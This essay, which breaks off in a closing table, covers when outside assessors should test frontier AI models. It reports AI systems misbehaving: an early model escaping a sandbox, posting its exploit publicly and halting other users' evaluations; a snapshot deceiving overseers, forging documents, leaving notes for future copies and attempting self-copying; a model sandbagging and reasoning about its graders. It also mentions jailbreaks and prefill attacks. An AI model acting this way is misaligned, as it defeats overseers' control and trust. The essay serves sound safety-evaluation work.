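# When to bring in outside assessors for frontier AI models, and how deeply

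## What outside assessors do, and why their timing is a choice

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. The companies that build these models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network with little human help. They also ask outside assessors to do part of this work. An outside assessor is a person or organization, public or private, that is independent of the developer and tests its model or reviews its safety work. Some assessors experiment on the model itself, while others only read the developer's results and judge whether its conclusions follow from them.

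An assessment can take from a few days to several weeks, and the model changes during that time. If assessors test an early version, their findings may not apply to the model that is released, but if they wait for the final version, the company may have already decided whether to release it by the time they report. Someone therefore has to choose when to assess the model and how much effort to spend, and so far it has mostly been the developer.

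### One model from training to release

Claude Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a good example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, describes the weeks before release in unusual detail.

Anthropic first trained the model on a huge amount of text, some from the public web and some from private collections or other models' output, and then shaped it into an assistant in a second phase called post-training. Along the way, the company saved versions of the model, which it calls snapshots but which are more commonly called checkpoints. These are the earliest thing an outsider can test. Anthropic also kept a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers learn little about how well it could have answered.

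Developers usually use a new model for their own coding and research before releasing it to customers, a stage called internal deployment. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage the company's systems. So for the first time, staff set aside 24 hours to review a model's behaviour before letting colleagues use it widely. The review went well, and internal use of an early version began on February 24. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents. In one behavioural test, an early version was told to break out of a closed-off computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on public websites without being asked. When a researcher told the model to stop one evaluation, it stopped all users' similar evaluations.

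Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk these versions carried when it first used them. Its automated tests had trouble imitating long sessions on networked computers, where the worst behaviour appeared. The most severe incidents all came from early versions, and later training greatly reduced the problem, so an outside assessor who saw only the finished model would probably have missed it.

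The next stage is the release candidate, the version a developer intends to release, with mitigations in place to lower its risk, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring or restricted access. Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots and based its final judgement on the release candidates and on the trend across training. Some tests were too slow to leave until the release candidate was ready. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model, and in an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model improves people's work on a task. For chemical and biological risks, both were done on an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic then compared automated scores and concluded that the earlier snapshot was about as capable, in the ways that affect risk, as the model it released.

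Two outside research organisations, METR and Epoch AI, also tested the model before release, as did some government bodies. Other partners received an early snapshot to test as they saw fit. On one simulated corporate network, the model completed an attack that the testers estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other frontier model had done. It failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control environment. On April 7, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to a small group of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

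The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists several events that could justify a fresh test after release. The developer may connect the model to new tools, such as web search, or retrain it for a particular field. Outsiders may find a way round the safeguards, or publish software that gets more out of the same model. A new version may also justify a test. When Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September 2026, METR tested the new model. Anthropic reports that METR's findings were consistent with the company's own view that the risk from automated AI research remained low.

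### Two stages: what the model can do, and whether the safeguards hold

Developers of frontier models have written safety frameworks, which set out in advance how they will respond to dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum's technical report *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) describes a two-stage process that these frameworks typically share.

The first stage is a capability assessment, in which the developer tests the model against a capability threshold. This threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which the developer's rules require stronger mitigations. Sometimes a rough comparison is enough to begin with. The developer compares a new model's scores with those of a model it has already evaluated and infers risk from the difference. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls this a relative capability assessment.

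If the model crosses the threshold, the second stage begins. The developer applies mitigations, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is low enough to go on with training or deployment. That decision depends partly on where the model will run and who will use it.

Real decisions don't always follow these two stages neatly. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had crossed that threshold, but applied strong filters and access controls anyway, so the second stage went ahead without a firm answer from the first. The largest decision about the model was to keep it from the general public. Anthropic made that decision because of what the model could do in cybersecurity, and states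 that its framework did not require it. Outside evidence can therefore matter even when no threshold determines how the developer should respond to it.

In the first stage, outside assessors can check whether the developer's tests measure the dangerous ability well. In the second, they can try to defeat the mitigations.

### Three jobs for an outsider

The Frontier Model Forum sorts outside assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

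Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. In replication, the assessor reruns the developer's tests. Suppose a company reports that its model fell just short of a threshold for autonomous AI research. Someone else should repeat those tests, since a scoring error or a small change in a prompt's wording could determine whether the model crosses the threshold. In a methodology review, the assessor examines the design of the tests without testing the model. A quiz on pathogens, for instance, may measure knowledge of general microbiology but reveal little about the ability to build a weapon. In a holistic review, the assessor checks the whole argument from evidence to conclusion for weak steps, such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as proof of safety. METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models is an example. Holistic reviewers often need material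 that isn't public. For its risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it would show some external reviewers the redacted passages and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

To assess robustness, outsiders test the developer's claims by other methods. In open-ended assessment, they choose the methods themselves, as the partners who tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks did. In adversarial testing, they attack the safeguards by writing jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's training to refuse) or by wearing down its refusals over a long conversation. The Frontier Model Forum reports that such testing often shows refusal training to be shallow, leaving the harmful ability accessible.

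In supplementation, outsiders provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks. To judge how much Mythos Preview could help with chemical weapons, Anthropic worked with two specialists who had long defensive experience of how such weapons are made. This can greatly improve a test, but it is a weaker check than the other two because the specialists contribute to the developer's assessment rather than producing their own.

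The Forum's report also indicates, form by form, when each is most useful:

| Form of assessment | What the assessor works on | Moment that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | A near-identical model and the original test procedure | Once results exist, above all surprising ones or ones close to a threshold |
| Methodology review | The design of the tests | Early, while the developer can still change the design |
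| Holistic review | The full safety argument and its evidence | Often the last step of a risk assessment |
| Open-ended assessment | A model representative of the one in use | Shortly before deployment, or after it |
| Adversarial testing | A model with its safeguards in place | Before or after deployment |
| Supplementation | New tests, built with the developer's staff | When expertise is missing or testing is at its busiest |

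The right time to bring in outside assessors depends on the work they will do. Someone reviewing test designs can change very little if they arrive in the final week, but adversarial testers can't attack safeguards until those safeguards exist.

Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research who posts on the forum LessWrong, instead separates assessors who generate new facts about a model from those who analyse existing evidence. He doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills look very different. The Forum's first function includes both kinds of work, because replication produces new facts while the two kinds of review analyse existing evidence. Buck's division is often more useful for planning, since a team that generates facts needs a model and time to test it, while a team that analyses evidence mostly has to wait for the developer to write something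 down.

### Who the assessors are

The Frontier Model Forum says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people combine skill in testing models with deep knowledge of a field such as biology.

Three of the best-known assessors are private organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) builds tasks that measure how well models can carry out long projects on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, tests how far models can help with laboratory work on viruses and other biological agents.

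Two more assessors are government bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for misuse and dangerous autonomy, and can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack. It sees models before release under voluntary agreements, which have limits. In September 2026, the institute disclosed that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A month later, a minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

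The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, whose published work includes an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In June 2026, the administration told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026). Its director resigned in July after three months in the job, as Stanciuc reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). By October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November article from the Associated Press, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The same article cites two former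 officials who say the White House has asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CAISSI is an outside assessor because it is still independent of the companies whose models it tests. Its independence from the White House is less clear, and critics quoted in the article worry that officials could soften its findings.

None of these bodies certifies a model as safe. The AI Security Institute considered the science too young for that, and described an independent evaluation as a snapshot of what a system can do and where it is vulnerable.

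### Who decides when, and how deeply

The Frontier Model Forum's one principle on timing is that developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", taking into account the model, its deployment, the assessors' qualifications and the risk. A test signal here is information accurate and early enough to change a decision.

Deeper testing takes longer. Before it changed its name, the AI Security Institute set out a scheme with three tiers of testing and rough timings for each. Light testing is automated and takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Standard testing also takes one to two weeks and adds human work, including elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. Elevated testing, with full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, can take several weeks. A worrying result at one tier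 triggers the next. The institute called this an ideal it was still working towards, and did not say how often a light test would miss something that a deeper one would catch. Mythos Preview went from first internal use to release in six weeks. An elevated assessment could fill most of that time, so to finish before release it would have to start at about the time staff began using the model.

The Forum's principle is sensible guidance. It rules out assessment for show, and the Forum adds that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any threshold, while one close to or past a threshold might also benefit from robustness testing. But this guidance comes from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) presents one of the Forum's papers on biological risk as preliminary thinking across its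 member firms. The Forum's report on outside assessment likewise describes what members do or have considered doing, and says that it prescribes no standard. It is unclear even on whether developers need outside assessors at all, since it says in one place that they "engage" assessors at the best times and in the summary that they "may engage" them.

There are decent reasons to leave the choice with developers. They know the training schedule and which checkpoint is worth testing, and they have to protect the model from theft while outsiders work on it. But they also want to release on time, and they decide how much access an assessor gets. Law can take away some of that choice, although MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains that the US executive order of June 2026 on advanced AI security keeps government testing before release voluntary. Where no law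 applies, a company that calls in assessors during the last week before release can always say that the signal would be most meaningful then, and an outsider can't use the principle to show that the company was wrong.

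## Testing early or late: what each can tell and what each can change

If assessors find a dangerous ability while a model is still in post-training, the developer can add training data, start building a filter or plan a restricted release, all before anyone has promised customers a date. But the model will keep changing after the assessors test it. Some of what they found will be gone by release, and later training may create problems they couldn't have tested for.

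Assessors who wait for the release candidate test a model very close to the one customers will use, so most of their findings will still hold at launch. But fixes are harder to make at that stage, because further training takes time and can undo results that other teams have already checked, and delaying the launch gives competitors more time. The developer may end up making only the fixes it can finish in a few days, or none.

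Whether it is worse to test early or late depends mainly on how much accuracy an assessor loses by testing early and how much harder problems are to fix later. Decision theory can be used to weigh the two.

### What a test is worth

The expected value of information is the expected loss from a decision-maker's best choice without it, minus the expected loss from the best choices with it. A test therefore has no value if its result could not change the decision, however accurate it is.

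The example below is illustrative. It uses invented numbers, and nobody has measured the real ones for any frontier model.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that the released model will be over a capability threshold. Releasing such a model without mitigations causes a loss of 100 units. Mitigations prevent the entire loss, and they cost 12 units if the developer adds them early and some larger amount, c, if it adds them late. The early test flags 70% of the models that will be over the threshold at release and clears 80% of the others. The late test classifies 90% of each group correctly. Both tests are free.

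With no test, the developer can release without mitigations, for an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, or add mitigations early, for a loss of 12. Adding them early is better, so a test helps only if it brings the expected loss below 12.

The early test raises an alarm for 30% of all models, 14% correctly (0.2 × 0.7) and 16% falsely (0.8 × 0.2). The developer pays 12 for mitigations after each alarm, which averages 3.6 per model. The test also misses the 6% of models that are over the threshold but raise no alarm (0.2 × 0.3), at 100 each, which adds 6. The total is 9.6, so the early test is worth 2.4. The margin is fairly narrow, because a model that the early test has cleared still has an 8.6% chance of being over the threshold. If mitigations cost less than 8.6, the developer should add them whatever the result, and the test would be worthless.

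The late test raises an alarm on 26% of models and misses another 2%, so its expected loss is 2 + 0.26c, where c is the loss from mitigating late. That is 6.7 if c is 18, much lower than the early test's expected loss, but 12.4 if c is 40, which is higher. The two tests are equally good when c is about 29.

At 12.4, the developer would have done better to skip the test and add mitigations at the start. Free information shouldn't make anyone worse off, but this information wasn't really free, because the cheap option expired while the developer waited for it.

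It can also run both tests, mitigating early if the early test raises an alarm and otherwise waiting for the late test. If the errors of the two tests are independent, 11.8% of all models pass the early test but raise an alarm in the late test, and both tests miss another 0.6%. The expected loss is 3.6 + 0.6 + 0.118c.

| Plan | Expected loss if late mitigations cost 18 | Expected loss if they cost 40 |
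|---|---|---|
| No test, mitigations added early by default | 12 | 12 |
| Early test only | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Late test only | 6.7 | 12.4 |
| Both tests | 6.3 | 8.9 |

Running both tests is best in each column, but one of them adds little. When late mitigations cost 18, adding an early test to a planned late one saves only 0.4. When they cost 40, adding a late test to a planned early one saves only 0.7. Most of the effort should therefore go into the late test if the likely fix is a filter that staff can switch on in the last week, and into the early test if the only real fix is more training.

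The assumption of independent errors matters a lot, because a second test only helps if it can fail in a different way from the first. Suppose instead that the early test would also have missed every dangerous model that the late test misses, perhaps because both use the same questions, while false alarms stay independent. Then running both tests is no better than running the better one alone, with a loss of 6.7 in one column and 9.6 in the other.

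The example is crude in other ways. Real mitigations are imperfect, a different starting chance would change every figure, and the developer can influence c by building a filter early and keeping it in reserve. The bottom line of the table also treats the early test as a forecast that has no effect on the model, whereas developers run early tests partly to change the model.

The first row resembles a real case. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had neither determined nor ruled out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution. Those protections make tests for such weapons somewhat less critical but do little about other dangers, and the outside test of Opus 4 that drew the most attention concerned a different danger.

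### Behaviour that changes during training

Some early work, such as methodology review, doesn't need a model. The Frontier Model Forum finds this kind of review most valuable early. Reviewers may notice that a test is so easy that it gives no warning, or so hard that a dangerous model could still fail it. If nobody corrects the flaw, it will still be there when the release candidate arrives. In the example, an early review of the late test could raise that 90% at a stage when changes cost the developer little.

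For open-ended assessment, the Forum prefers a model close to release or already in use, because assessors of an earlier model may spend their time on development quirks that users will never encounter. Both judgements are sensible, but the Forum gives no figures for how often early assessors spend time on such quirks or how often late assessments come too late.

They also assume that the finished model is the most informative one. This is probably right for most dangerous abilities, since a model that can plan a cyberattack on release day can also do it in a test that week. It is less obviously right for bad intentions. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a final checkpoint may hide what earlier ones would have shown.

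According to Apollo, a scheming model, one that covertly pursues unintended aims, escapes detection only if it meets two conditions. It must be good enough at hiding to avoid visibly bad actions for as long as its developers can oversee it, and its reasoning must be too opaque for anyone to work out from it how the model would have acted in other circumstances. If either condition fails, a good assessor can catch the final model. But a model that meets both conditions at the end of training may not have met them throughout. Halfway through, it may still write down its plans in plain words, and later training may remove those words without removing the aim.

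Apollo Research thinks scheming is probably easier to detect during training, but calls itself "very uncertain" about this. It also accepts that scheming could arise without leaving visible traces at any point, in which case testing earlier checkpoints would fail too. Nobody has yet seen a scheming model outside an experiment, so assessors have nothing to calibrate their tests on.

Better evidence supports a more modest claim, that a model's written reasoning about tests changes a great deal during training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined checkpoints from the training of o3, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They counted how often the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.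 The rate on such tests rose from 2% to 20.6% over the period they studied.

The checkpoints came from o3's own training. The company was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, to improve o3's capabilities, and had not yet begun safety training. None of the training tasks were alignment tests. On capability tests the rate stayed at zero, so the model had not simply started calling everything a test.

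This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also tracked what they call metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about graders, rewards or monitors that lie outside the story the model has been given. They found that it increased on capability tests as well. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the change, since in one scenario metagaming rose steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same. More recent OpenAI models showed a similar increase.

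They then compared a checkpoint from late in this phase with the o3 that OpenAI deployed. In one scenario, the model has to keep a log and is pressured to falsify it. Before safety training, the model misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and metagamed in 54.9%. The deployed model misbehaved in 0.7% and metagamed in 2.7%. An assessor who saw only the deployed model would have reported an almost clean result, which may have been correct. But OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing its reasons down, and an assessor who had seen the earlier checkpoint would at least know to ask which.

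The same comparison shows that an early test can also understate a problem. In another scenario, the model learns that if it scores high on a quiz, its developers will remove its knowledge and not deploy it. Before safety training, the model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of runs. The deployed model did so in 10.8%, and its rate of metagaming was 54.5%, up from 23.5%. Assessors who tested only the earlier checkpoint would have found almost no deliberate underperformance and missed a problem in the released model.

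These findings support testing the same scenarios at several points in training, because no one could have guessed the results at one end of the run from those at the other. They don't show that o3 is a schemer. The post reports that the model showed no sign of a villainous persona, and that in one scenario it misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start, while its metagaming increased.

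Apollo Research calls this kind of work a training-run assessment and proposes three forms, including checkpoint evaluations and data inspections. In a checkpoint evaluation, assessors test versions of the model saved during training. In the simplest arrangement, the developer runs the assessors' fixed set of tests and sends back the transcripts. Apollo thinks developers should start doing this right away. In a data inspection, assessors look at what went into the model, such as fine-tuning datasets and reinforcement learning tasks. This could tell them whether training rewarded the bad behaviour, which testing a checkpoint cannot do.

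The third form is a process review, in which the developer keeps a log of what went wrong during training and how staff responded. Staff who notice alarming reasoning may reasonably respond by adding examples of nicer reasoning to the training data. But if they do this twenty times, they may have trained the model to write reasoning that they like to read, and nobody could tell without the log.

Apollo's most practical point is that assessing a release candidate delays the release for as long as the assessment lasts, while assessors can study a training run as it happens. If this works, a developer could have more outside testing without delaying the release, which would weaken the usual excuse for limiting outside assessors to the last week before release.

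But Apollo also suggests that in the early years it probably makes sense not to tie the analysis to the release schedule, because most of the benefit will come from learning how to do it. The first such assessments may therefore have no influence on the models they examine. Apollo plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in their adoption.

### The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4

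Apollo is enthusiastic about earlier testing even after an awkward experience with it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it hired Apollo to test an early snapshot for sabotage and deception. Anthropic quoted the result at length in its May 2025 system card, and Apollo later published its own account, so this case of outside advice before release is unusually well documented.

Apollo's tests place a model in a fictional job, give it a goal, and let it discover that it could reach the goal by deceiving the people in charge. The snapshot did this more than any frontier model Apollo had studied. In some runs, it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way. It still advised against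 deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally."

Anthropic had noticed much the same behaviour in its own tests. It attributed most of it to the snapshot being far too willing to obey harmful system prompts, the standing instructions that a business or developer gives a model at the start of a conversation. Most of Apollo's tests used a system prompt that told the model to pursue its goal above all else. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think this omission fully explained the problem, and it needed several different changes to its alignment training to correct it.

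The changes seem to have reduced the flaw itself. One set of tests used a system prompt instructing the model to run a medical advice app that was really a way to sell sham products. Early snapshots almost always complied with such prompts, but the final model complied much less often, at a rate similar to that of earlier Claude models.

The contribution of Apollo's test is harder to judge. Its findings largely matched what Anthropic had already seen, so Anthropic might have made the same changes without them. As in the worked example, a second alarm adds little for a developer that has already decided to act on the first. The test may have been more useful to the public, who could compare an outsider's judgement with the company's.

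Anthropic did not have results from the same tests on the final model before release. It believed that the model now behaved roughly like other deployed models in such scenarios, based on similar ones it had explored with its own automated audit tool. The first direct comparison came after release, in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* (June 2025).

Apollo ran its tests in two main versions. In the first, it told the model only what its goal was, or in one scenario gave it no goal. The released model schemed about half as often as the early snapshot, a statistically significant drop. Scheming fell in five of the seven scenarios and rose in one. In the second version, Apollo also told the model that it must achieve the goal and that nothing else mattered. Scheming did not change significantly overall, falling in four scenarios and rising in three.

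So Anthropic was partly right. The released model was better, but even in the gentler version it schemed more than any of the Claude Sonnet models that Apollo Research had tested, so it was not quite "roughly in line with other deployed models". The result under the strong push also fits somewhat poorly with Anthropic's diagnosis. If obedience to system prompts had been the main cause, one might expect the fix to help most when the system prompt was forceful. Perhaps it didn't because the goals in these tests, such as promoting renewable energy, are harmless in themselves, and Anthropic had trained the model to resist harmful instructions rather than insistent ones. Neither company has published a test of this explanation.

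Apollo Research has since had doubts about its advice. It didn't know how Anthropic had trained the snapshot, what mitigations the company would add, or which safety level it would assign to the model. It also found it hard to infer from toy scenarios what would happen in real use. In hindsight, it would rather have recommended that Anthropic find out where the scheming came from and do more safety training before deploying the model. That advice suits an early test better, because the developer intends to change the snapshot anyway. The assessor can be more useful by saying what needs to change, and leave the question of whether to release the model to a test of the release candidate.

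The original wording makes more sense for internal use. Apollo also advised against internal deployment, and a developer's own staff may already be using an early snapshot. The worst incidents with Claude Mythos Preview a year later involved early versions in internal use, so a test done well before public release can still come late for the developer's staff.

### Fixes that came in time and one that didn't

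The Anthropic system card also describes several problems that the company found itself, and these give some idea of the consequences of finding a problem late.

In one early snapshot, attackers could easily get harmful answers by writing the first few words of the model's reply. Targeted mitigations reduced this weakness to slightly above the level of earlier models. Another early checkpoint sometimes responded as if it worked for a fictional poultry company. Anthropic traced this to one of its own research papers. The training data included about 150,000 published transcripts from the paper's experiments, without the instructions explaining that the setting was fictional. Anthropic added a dataset to correct the error, and this largely worked.

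A third problem was that the model would generally continue trying to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers if it believed it had already begun a viable attempt. Anthropic added specific mitigations only very late in training, and the behaviour was still largely present in the released model. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate danger, because the model rarely started such an attempt and the company trusted its security to stop one.

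These are three anecdotes about a single model. The problem found late may have been the hardest to fix, in which case an earlier start might not have helped much. Still, Anthropic blames the timing, and nothing in the other two cases contradicts that.

Because the model had seen the transcripts about the poultry company, Anthropic could also no longer trust tests related to that paper, and no later training could fix this. Training on material from a test can ruin the test, which complicates the plan of testing both early and late. If the developer uses what it learned from the early test to train the model, the late test may measure how well the model learned the test.

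Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) states that early alignment tests of Opus 4 influenced its training mostly in general ways, such as by leading staff to train more against harmful behaviour or put more emphasis on system prompts. As an experiment, however, staff also made a few dozen training prompts with the tool they used for the alignment audit.

Anthropic is confident that this didn't spoil the audit. The sample was tiny, it had no visible effect even on the behaviours it targeted, the tool generates new scenarios as it runs, and staff added dozens of new tests afterwards. These are good reasons, but they also imply that an audit could be spoiled if the developer trains on thousands of such prompts or the assessors use a fixed list of questions.

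Apollo had not shared the full details of its tests with Anthropic. A developer can't train on scenarios it has never seen, so this secrecy makes the June comparison more believable. It probably also made it harder for Anthropic to run the tests itself on the final model. An assessor that keeps its tests secret should book time for the retest when it agrees to do the first test, because nobody else can run it.

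### Recording what changed between versions

Version drift is the difference between the model assessors tested and the model the developer released. Some drift is unavoidable in any early test. Before February 2025, the AI Security Institute considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, earlier versions similar enough to the one the company would deploy. It said that how to define similarity was an open scientific question, and there is still no agreed measure.

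A developer can at least write down what it knows. For Opus 4, the two companies' accounts are detailed enough to fill in most of such a record:

| | Snapshot that Apollo tested | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Point in training | Early snapshot | Final version |
| Known flaws in training | No examples of harmful system prompts in fine-tuning | Several changes to correct obedience to them |
| Late fixes | None yet | Mitigations against continuing an escape attempt |
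| Safeguards around the model | Unknown to Apollo | Stronger protections, mainly against biological misuse |
| Apollo's tests before release | Yes | No |
| Apollo's tests after release | Earlier results reused | Yes, in June 2025 |

A reader with such a record in May 2025 would have seen at once that the outside result no longer described the released model, and that nobody had repeated Apollo's tests on the repaired version. The system card makes this clear where it discusses Apollo's findings, but readers have to collect the table's other details from elsewhere in the document and from Apollo's later account.

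The record should also include the test conditions. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews how engineers manage this kind of training, recommends testing new and old versions under the same conditions. It cites work by Hochlehnert and colleagues showing that scores on reasoning tests shift with the prompt format, the software, and the settings that control randomness in the model's output. If a score drops from 40% to 30% and someone updated the software between tests, the model may not have changed.

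*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studied the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, is a good example of how to do this. It compared 16 checkpoints, covering the stages before reinforcement learning, 13 points during it, and the final release. Every checkpoint received the same 76 tasks, system prompt, and limit on answer length. The model always produced its most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness. One AI model graded every answer, and a second graded them all again in case the first was biased. With everything else fixed, a difference between checkpoints most likely comes from the training.

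Comparing the tested version with the released one is much easier for a small open model than for a frontier model that works for hours with software tools. The Frontier Model Forum points out that frontier models vary from one run to the next even when nobody changes anything. So the developer should first run the tests twice on the tested version to learn how much scores vary by chance. It should also keep a copy of that version, so that if the released model gets a strange result six months later, the two can be run side by side.

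Comparing results task by task is safer than relying on an average. In Apollo's tests with the strong push, the overall rate for Opus 4 barely changed, although the rate rose in some scenarios and fell in others. Anthropic likewise found that some snapshots did better on biological and other weapons tests and others on cybersecurity or autonomy. To be cautious, it based its safety report on the scores from all the snapshots.

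Reporting the worst result from any snapshot is a good rule for capabilities. If an earlier snapshot could do something dangerous, the released model may well be able to do it too with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. The rule is less suitable for tendencies such as deception, because a developer that followed it could never get credit for repairing a fault. But if the developer reported only the final snapshot, it could hide how it made the fault disappear, so for tendencies it should report results from the whole series.

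### When to test again

The case for repeating an outside test is clearest when the developer has changed the model because of what the test found. The assessor then knows exactly what to look for, and the developer has the strongest motive to believe that the fix worked. Anthropic's judgement about the final Opus 4 was reasonable, but it proved only partly right when Apollo ran its tests again. Ideally, the same assessor would repeat the same tests and add some new ones, in case the model has learned to behave better only in the old scenarios.

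When the developer has only continued ordinary training, a simpler check may be enough. The developer can run the same automated tests on both versions under the same conditions, and ask the outside assessor back if the results differ by more than chance would explain. Anthropic relied on a comparison like this for the expert red-teaming of Mythos Preview.

The method can fail when the automated tests don't measure what changed. Anthropic's automated tests had trouble imitating the long sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview behaved worst, so similar scores on those tests would have been little evidence about that behaviour. A developer should therefore carry over an outside finding only if it can name an automated test that has tracked the same ability or tendency in earlier versions. Otherwise, it needs to bring the outside assessors back.

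Changes around the model can also be a reason to test. The AI Security Institute gives the examples of longer context windows, which let a model take in more material at once, and a new option for customers to fine-tune the model. It would also test during training, when a model outperforms the best existing ones on general benchmarks. This trigger is useful because it doesn't depend on a launch date, but it can miss a model that becomes more dangerous in one field without outperforming the others overall.

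A retest is most valuable while the developer can still easily act on the result. In the worked example, adding a late test to an early one saved 3.3 when late mitigations cost 18, and 0.7 when they cost 40. Before the retest, the developer should decide how it would respond to a bad result and prepare that response. It can often restrict access for a few weeks or leave out a risky tool even when it can't do more training.

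*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes continuous assessment instead of a choice between early and late testing. Outside assessors would work inside the developer, with access like that of its own staff. They could then follow a model through its entire lifecycle, look into new concerns as they come up, and check whether a fix still works months later. A serious incident or an important change would lead to a more focused investigation. Where this isn't feasible yet, the paper suggests periodic reviews, with extra ones after major events, but only as a stopgap.

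With continuous access, Apollo could have followed the repair of Opus 4 as it happened and would have known about the missing dataset before writing its advice. But such work takes time and staff on both sides, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and even assessors who are always present can't test everything a developer trains. They would need a rule for deciding which snapshots to test fully, and the record of changes is the natural place to start.

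## Whether the test is good enough to rely on

The worked example took each test's error rates as given. Developers of real frontier models rarely have such figures. To get them, they would need to run the test on a collection of models that everyone agrees are dangerous.

Without error rates, a reader has to look for other signs that a test works. Evaluation-science maturity is how well established it is that a test measures what it claims to, gives repeatable results, has a known error, and leaves room for models to score higher than they do now. A test can be mature enough for one use, such as ranking ten models, but not for another, such as judging how dangerous the best of them is.

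### Why a failed task proves less than a completed one

If a model breaks into a realistic test network, it can do at least that much. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call this a lower bound on its abilities. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody has a principled way to tell these cases apart, so tests can't set an upper bound.

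OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw in software, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. A project called Naptime then gave it a better scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its attempts. With it, the model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times.

When a test elicits an ability weakly, a success can be much stronger evidence than a failure. To use invented numbers, suppose again that there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability succeeds on the test only 30% of the time, while a model without it succeeds 1% of the time. If the model succeeds, the chance that it has the ability rises from 20% to 88%. If it fails, the chance falls only to 15%. If much better elicitation let models with the ability succeed 95%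 of the time, a failure would lower the chance to about 1%.

A success on an immature test can therefore warn of danger, but a failure can't rule it out. The warning is reliable only if the success is genuine. If a model without the ability could succeed 20% of the time by finding the answers in a hidden file, a success on the weak test would raise the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to only 27%.

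Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception in principle. People who misuse a model can only use the abilities they can draw out of it. If testers are better at this than any likely attacker, their failure to find a dangerous ability is real evidence that attackers would fail too. Testers might have an advantage because they can use a version without safety training, but they lose that advantage if someone steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart think current tests don't meet this standard. They see no comparable standard for a model pursuing its own aims, since it might use abilities that no tester found.

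Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, are more willing to rely on low scores, and regard a score below that of human experts as a natural threshold for ruling out chemical and biological risk. This is reasonable if the testers tried at least as hard as an attacker would, but only until someone publishes a better scaffold. A developer that rules out a danger this way should state how much effort went into the test and when it will reassess the risk.

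### Seven things to check

| Check | Question | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the score track the real-world harm? | Models do well on the test but much worse on messier versions of the same work |
| Repeatability | Would another run, or similar tasks, give much the same score? | The score changes a lot when testers change the tasks or software |
| Elicitation | Did testers bring out the most the model can do? | Scores still rise with a larger budget, or the model refuses tasks |
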